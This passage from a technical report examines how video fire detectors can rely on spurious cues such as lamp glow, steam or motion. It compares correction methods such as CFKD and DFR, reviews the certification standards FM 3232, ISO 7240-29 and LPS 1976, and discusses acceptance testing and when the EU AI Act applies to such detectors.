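1. An image generator changes a training picture as little as possible until the network's answer changes. Starting from a harmless loading bay, it looks for a version that the network classifies as fire.
2. A person compares the two pictures. If the generator has added flames, the network was right to change its answer, and the person discards the new picture. If the generator has only made a lamp more orange, the picture joins the training set with the label "no fire".
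3. The same happens in the other direction. If the generator removes the glow from a picture of a fire, leaves the flame, and the network answers "no fire", the picture joins the training set as "fire".
4. The developer retrains the network and can repeat the process. The share of altered pictures in which the fire itself has changed, called feedback accuracy, should rise as the network comes to rely on the fire.

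The third step would supply images of fires without a glow, which are the hardest fires to film. CFKD can therefore work even when the training set has no such images, whereas GroupDRO and DFR need examples from every group. But the generator learned from the same training images, so it may be unable to produce a convincing flame in daylight.

### What the comparisons found

Bender and colleagues, including Delzer, compared these methods in 2025, and Delzer and Bender tested them again under more conditions in 2026. The figures for GroupDRO, P-ClArC and CFKD are identical in the five conditions the studies share, so the second study doesn't independently confirm the first.

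The networks in these two studies classified squares by brightness, faces by expression or hair colour, tissue samples by whether they contained cancer, and ovarian follicles by stage of growth. Neither study included images of fire. Except in the follicle task, each network had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric conditions, the cue matched the class in 98% of those images. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups for five of the nine conditions in the 2026 study. Guessing would give 50%.

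| Images and spurious cue | Uncorrected | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces, opacity of a watermark | 51.3 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Tissue, colour cast of the hospital | 55.3 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, same cue in one class only | 75.4 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
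| Follicles, size | 72.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine conditions. Its advantage over DFR depends heavily on how many images DFR can use. On the follicles, where DFR could use 93 images per group, CFKD led by only 1.2 points, compared with 10.6 in the 2025 paper. In the other conditions, DFR had eight images per group. The networks had usually memorised all 32 of these images already, so there was almost no loss left to correct.

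The tissue images are the nearest parallel to warm light in a fire picture, because the cue is a colour cast over the whole image. In the fourth row of the table, the two casts were equally common in healthy tissue, but 98% of the cancer images had the same one. Adding only lamps to a fire dataset produces much the same pattern, with a glow in half of the harmless images and nearly all of the fires. On the tissue images, CFKD did not raise average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. In two other conditions with this kind of imbalance, CFKD did raise the average, from 68.1% to 91.5% for the squares and from 59.4% to 86.6% for the smiling faces.

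Choosing the best version of a corrected network was difficult throughout. The smallest groups had two validation images each, so their measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Some versions of RR-ClArC that looked equally good in validation performed very differently in the final test.

Good group labels were also hard to obtain. SpRAy, the program that sorts relevance maps into groups, gave Delzer and Bender no usable labels in four of the nine conditions. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, RR-ClArC reached only 68.8%, less than the uncorrected network. Labels should be easier to obtain at an industrial site, where the lighting controls may record which lamps were on in each frame.

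CFKD does not need group labels, but it needs a judge for the altered pictures. In most tests, the judge was a second network trained on unbiased images. Bender and colleagues also successfully used a human judge on the squares. When the judge's answers were random, the network did no better than guessing. At four altered pictures per image and five seconds per picture, one person would need about five and a half hours to judge a set of 1,000 images, and about 96 hours for D-Fire's training set.

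CFKD also depends on its image generator. On the tissue images, replacing that generator with any of three alternatives gave average accuracies of 48.4% to 55.3%, no better than the uncorrected network.

### From whole images to boxes

All these tests used networks that give one answer per image. No published test seems to have applied GroupDRO, DFR, ClArC or CFKD to a fire detector that draws boxes. A balanced training set can be used with such a detector directly, but the other methods need changes.

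A single frame can contain both a flame in daylight and a glowing lamp, so each region needs its own group label. For DFR, the developer would have to balance regions instead of images, and refit the outputs that decide between fire and smoke without changing those that place the boxes. ClArC would need the cue's direction in each part of the frame, because an average over the whole frame would mix the lamp with the flame. In CFKD, the generator would have to alter the image until one box's score crossed the threshold, and the person labelling the altered image would have to draw a new box if the flame had moved.

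A simpler approach would be to crop each box the detector outputs and have a classifier check it. The developer could then correct the classifier using any of these methods without modification, but the classifier could not recover fires that the detector missed.

### Learning from motion

Balancing the training images can't teach a single-frame detector how flames flicker or smoke drifts. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on Project RISE's video clips of industrial smoke, but even that network gained little from the order of the frames.

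Cao, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *STCNet*, obtained more from the same clips by making the motion explicit. STCNet takes eight frames from each clip and calculates how much each pixel changes from one to the next:

difference = min(α × |frame i − frame i+1|, 255)

The factor α amplifies faint changes, such as those from thin smoke. One network processes the frames, and a second network of the same design processes the differences. The two networks add their intermediate results together at three levels of detail.

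STCNet's average F-score was 0.885, compared with 0.826 for the image network alone and 0.823 for the best earlier method. A simpler version that combined the two networks only at the end reached 0.872, so most of the gain came from supplying the frame differences. STCNet outscored the earlier method by 0.90 to 0.87 on later days and by 0.88 to 0.81 on camera views absent from training. The result on new views is good evidence that motion can help a network work with a new camera.

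It did not solve the problem of steam. Cao and colleagues show that light steam and a large bank of moving fog caused false detections, and that the detector missed smoke almost completely hidden by steam.

More recent results are mixed. Hamdan and colleagues found that a multi-frame version of their best network had a lower F-score on GWFP (92.4%) than the single-image version (95.1%). For fog, they used a system that first detects motion. Its false alarm rate was only 0.40%, but its detection rate was 77.94%. They state that motion was necessary to suppress false alarms in fog, but give no result without it. They also labelled their fog training pairs by estimating the motion between two frames. If the test labels were made the same way, the test favoured a motion-based system.

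Motion can itself be a spurious cue. If fires move in the training clips and most harmless scenes are still, a network can learn to treat movement as fire. It then raises an alarm for a rotating beacon but misses a smouldering pile that barely changes. Camera movement can cause the same problem. All of GWFP's ember videos came from drones, so a network trained to separate them from harmless footage taken by fixed cameras could succeed by detecting background movement.

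Testers can check whether a network uses flicker by repeating one frame of a fire to make a motionless clip. If it does, the score should drop somewhat. They can also add camera shake to a harmless clip, which should have little effect on the score.

### Checking the correction

A camera that supplied hard negatives no longer counts as a held-out camera, so the developer should test the retrained detector on the lamps used in training, on other lamps in view of the same cameras, and on cameras that contributed nothing to training. The network has learned to recognise particular lamps if, for example, the false alarm rate was 40% in all three tests before retraining and is now 2% on the training lamps, but still 35% on the other lamps and 38% on the new cameras.

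The old and new detectors also need comparable thresholds. Retraining with many images without fire can lower all scores, which reduces false alarms at a fixed threshold even if the detector still scores lamps higher than flames. For a fair comparison, the developer can set each threshold so that both detectors miss the same share of one set of fires, and then compare false alarms on other images. The set of fires should include a known proportion without the suspected cue.

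Results for each group show what an overall accuracy hides. These are the error rates for the glow-and-flame models at a threshold of 0.5:

| Group | Original model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Fire with a glow, missed | 0% | 10% |
| Fire without a glow, missed | 100% | 10% |
| No fire, with a glow, false alarm | 100% | 10% |
| No fire, without a glow, false alarm | 0% | 10% |

The second row is the hardest to measure, because every test fire must be a real flame without a glow. As before, showing a miss rate below 10% takes 29 fires without a miss. A developer who tries many versions of the network should use separate fires to choose between them. Otherwise, the chosen version may have detected all 29 by chance.

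Removing one cue can also lead the network to rely on another. In Delzer and Bender's study, SpRAy sometimes grouped the pictures by a feature that nobody had planned, such as the background colour behind a face or a black bar that appeared in only one class of tissue image. A fire detector that can no longer use the glow may start to depend on smoke or dark surroundings. After each round of retraining, the developer should therefore repeat the flame-by-cue test with other cues, including those that had little effect before.

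## Do product tests and legal duties catch reliance on the wrong cue?

Most sites buy their detector ready-made and cannot retrain it or inspect its training images, but they can ask for a certificate. To obtain one, the manufacturer sends sample detectors to a testing laboratory, which lights a set of fires in front of them, exposes them to lamps and other harmless stimuli, and checks that they withstand heat, damp, vibration and electrical faults. These tests can reveal that a detector mistakes an ordinary floodlight for fire, but they are much less likely to reveal that it relies on something peculiar to its training images.

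### The standards for video detectors

FM Approvals' *Examination Standard for Video Image Fire Detectors for Automatic Fire Alarm Signaling* (2023), known as FM 3232, covers devices that detect both smoke and flame. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists it among the laboratory's test standards on its page *FM Approvals*. FM Approvals expects installers to follow NFPA 72, the US National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code, and refers to that code for wiring, circuit supervision and backup power, but not for test fires or lamps.

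The current edition of the international standard ISO 7240-29, ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2024), covers video fire detectors that work in visible light. It replaced a technical specification, ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2017), which ISO has withdrawn. ISO sells the full text, but the public preview of the final proof, ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2023), contains the main requirements and the test headings. *Video Fire Detectors and Detection Systems* (2021), a guide by Britain's Fire Industry Association (FIA), explains how the 2017 version assigned fires to each type of detector and scored the results.

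BRE Global's *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1976* (2024) is a British standard for video flame detectors. UL's *Video and Thermal Image Detectors for Fire Alarm Systems* (2024), or UL 2684, is the newest of the group and also covers thermal cameras. Its full text must be bought too, and the public catalogue entry does not describe its tests.

| | FM 3232 | ISO 7240-29 | LPS 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
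| Test fires | Smoke from paper, wood, a flammable liquid and smouldering material; flames from pans of heptane and alcohol, a methane jet and cardboard boxes | For smoke detectors: smouldering wood and cotton, polyurethane, heptane and decalin (a solvent). For flame detectors: wood, polyurethane and methylated spirit | A small gas flame for most measurements; test fires at the shortest and longest range the manufacturer claims |
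| Required harmless stimuli | Sunlight (outdoor models), arc welding, an electric heater, and incandescent, fluorescent and halogen lamps | Fluorescent, metal halide and halogen lamps, and an LED beacon | A steady infrared lamp; light on rippling water (outdoor models) |
| Scoring | No false alarm from the stimuli; an alarm within 30 seconds for flaming fires | An alarm for each test fire; no alarm or fault signal from the lamps | No false alarm from the stimuli; a limit on how far the response distance may change |
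| Assessment of the site | No | No, but a companion document covers it | No |

### How much the lamp tests reveal

FM Approvals tests detectors with all four combinations of fire and a misleading cue, such as a halogen floodlight. The sensitivity tests use a fire without the floodlight. The false-stimulus test uses the floodlight alone and then with a fire. A 30-day trial in an ordinary office involves neither. A detector that raised an alarm at a floodlight, or recognised flames only beside one, should therefore fail.

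The alcohol fire tests for reliance on orange, because alcohol burns with a pale, bluish flame. However, FM Approvals lets the manufacturer declare a detection distance for each fuel and then verifies it. A detector that detected heptane fires from 60 metres but alcohol fires from only 10 could pass with both figures on its data sheet. A buyer could take this gap as a hint that the detector depends on colour, though alcohol flames are also fainter.

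ISO's choice of compulsory lamps is odd, given what triggers detectors in practice. Tests with incandescent and sodium lamps, whose colours are among the closest to a flame's, are optional, as are tests with rotating beacons and arc welding. Although ISO requires that detectors "shall be immune to phenomena that can cause unwanted alarms", laboratories run each optional test only if the manufacturer claims immunity to the stimulus it covers. A buyer with sodium lamps in the yard therefore needs to see the test report as well as the certificate, to check whether the detector was tested with them.

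BRE Global also limits how much a harmless light may affect the detection of a real flame. The laboratory first finds the greatest distance at which the detector responds to a gas flame within 30 seconds. It then places a 300-watt infrared lamp half a metre from the flame, leaves the lamp on for five minutes with the flame hidden, and measures the distance again with the flame in view. The longer of the two distances may be at most 1.14 times the shorter. A detector that responds from 25 metres without the lamp must respond from between 21.9 and 28.5 metres with it. A flame's area in the picture shrinks with the square of the distance, so the lamp may change the flame size needed for an alarm by at most about 30%.

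The limit applies in both directions, so it could also catch a lamp that makes the detector more responsive to flames, as the dock lamp did in the earlier example.

Another British test could expose reliance on dark surroundings. For outdoor models, the laboratory lights a white screen behind the flame to 10,000 lux and applies the same 1.14 limit. For indoor models, it lights the screen to only 1,000 lux, not much brighter than the laboratory's own 200 to 800 lux, so an indoor detector could pass and still miss a flame in strong sunlight.

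### Passing a fire test for another reason

A test fire can give off smoke, flame and reflected light together, so an alarm does not show which of them triggered the detector. BRE's researchers had this problem when they tried out smoke tests for video detectors. According to FIA, flickering reflections of the flames on the background interfered with the results, so the team had to build a box 2.4 metres high around the fire.

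ISO accepts this ambiguity for type AB detectors, which detect smoke and flame without reporting them separately and may pass a smoke test by responding to a flame. FIA's example is the smouldering cotton test, where such a detector could respond to the glowing wicks. It might then miss smoke from cotton smouldering out of sight behind a pallet. A site operator worried about smouldering can instead choose a product certified separately as type A (smoke) and type B (flame), which must give the correct signal for each.

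The background matters too. In BRE's trials, video smoke detectors found an average of 58% of small smoke plumes that contrasted with the background, and about 52% of those close to it in colour. FIA points out that these were hard tests, which traditional detectors would probably have failed. FIA's *Video Fire Detection Systems* (2024) reports that the 2024 ISO edition dropped the requirement to detect whitish smoke against a white background, and that laboratories may now vary the background's lighting instead of its colour. This gives a detector that depends on contrast a better chance of passing. UK experts opposed the change, and the UK voted against the new edition.

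### What a fixed list cannot find

None of the three lists of stimuli includes steam, which was the main source of false detections at the Pittsburgh coke plants. A committee could add steam, but adding a cue peculiar to one training set is harder because people may not know it exists. For example, if most of a manufacturer's fire footage came from one test hall with corrugated walls, the detector might raise its score for any corrugated wall, and tests in a laboratory with plain walls would not reveal this.

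A published list also lets the manufacturer film the same heater and lamps and use the footage as hard negatives, and the detector may then learn to reject only those lamps. Laboratories could reduce this risk by changing the models, colours and positions of the lamps without telling manufacturers in advance.

The 30-day trial depends less on a list, but one detector in a clean office is exposed to few forklifts or vents. Even for offices, 30 days without a false alarm are consistent with a true rate of up to about one every ten days (3 ÷ 30 per day). At that rate, 20 cameras would produce two false alarms a day.

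After a software update, the product in use may no longer behave like the one that was tested. Retraining can change how a network responds to every lamp on the list, even if the surrounding program stays the same. FM Approvals requires a new release number for any change to the main software, and the manufacturer must report product changes before introducing them. The standard does not specify which tests a retrained network has to repeat. BRE Global asks for a description of the program's modules and, on request, the full source code, but neither shows which cues a trained network uses.

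Adjusting a detector on site can also take it outside the conditions in which it was tested. ISO allows settings for which the manufacturer claims no conformity, provided that selecting them requires a code or special tool and the device or its documents carry a warning. Anyone who changes a detector's threshold to stop false alarms should check whether the new value is one of these settings.

### Acceptance tests and change control

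The basic difficulty with product tests, according to FIA, is that "the environment forms an integral part of the detector". ISO therefore produced a companion document, *Fire detection and alarm systems* (ISO/TS 7240-30, 2022), on the design, installation, commissioning and servicing of video fire detection systems.

According to FIA, the document requires a performance test on site after installation. The designer must consider likely false alarms and check that any masked areas serve their purpose. Every three months, someone must compare each camera's picture with the one taken on the day of installation. The annual alarm test follows the manufacturer's recommended method, and FIA calls the details vague. The document also requires independent certification of the installed system, which FIA considers unsuited to the UK, where installation companies certify their own work.

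A site can therefore pass every formal step without anyone testing the detector against the site's own lamps and vents. The owner can largely fix this by writing the flame-by-cue test into the purchase contract, with a list of the stimuli that occur on that site. The British distance measurement is easy to use here. With the camera fixed, the fire crew moves a small burner along the hall and notes the greatest distance at which it triggers an alarm, first with the lamps off and then with them on. If the distances are 30 and 20 metres, the ratio is 1.5, well above 1.14, and the site can ask the supplier to explain the difference before paying.

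For updates, the contract can rule out automatic installation and require notice of any retraining. The site keeps recordings of its test fires and of harmless scenes, and should run the old and new versions on both and compare the results clip by clip. For example, if the old version raises false alarms on 6 of 200 harmless clips and the new one on 4 that the old version handled correctly, the new one may have learned a different cue, even though it raises fewer false alarms. The site can then trial the new version silently on a few cameras and go back to the old one if necessary.

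Neither measure will find every cue, so a site still needs other detectors for the fires the cameras miss. FM Approvals states that video detectors are not intended as a direct replacement for standard open-area protection. A ceiling detector may catch a fire the camera missed, but the site loses the camera's early warning.

### When the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A fire detector can fall into this class in two ways.

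One way a detector can count as high-risk under the Act is through its use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, gives fire alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example.

The other way is through EU product law. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under one of the product laws listed in the Act and needs assessment by an outside body. The EU's law on construction products, which covers fire detectors for buildings, is not on that list. The same detector may therefore be high-risk at one site and not at another:

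| Site | Likely position under the Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing centre | Covered, in line with the recital |
| Power station, gas plant or waterworks | Probably covered if the detector protects the supply |
| Road tunnel | Possibly covered, as part of road traffic |
| Ordinary warehouse, factory or sawmill | Probably not covered, unless a listed product law applies |

The duties on data address spurious cues more directly than any lamp test does. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the setting where the system will work. A manufacturer would struggle to meet this duty for a power station detector if its images included no lit machine halls. The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust, its instructions must give its accuracy figures, and people must be able to oversee and override it.

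However, the Act prescribes no test fires, lamps or maximum false alarm rate. For the infrastructure uses, the manufacturer assesses its own system without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Retraining could count as a substantial modification, but a change that the manufacturer planned for in the original assessment does not.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them. Under the European Commission's proposal for that law, they would start no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the product route. Until the duties apply, and at sites outside the Act's scope, a buyer who wants to know what the training images contained has to make disclosure a condition of purchase.
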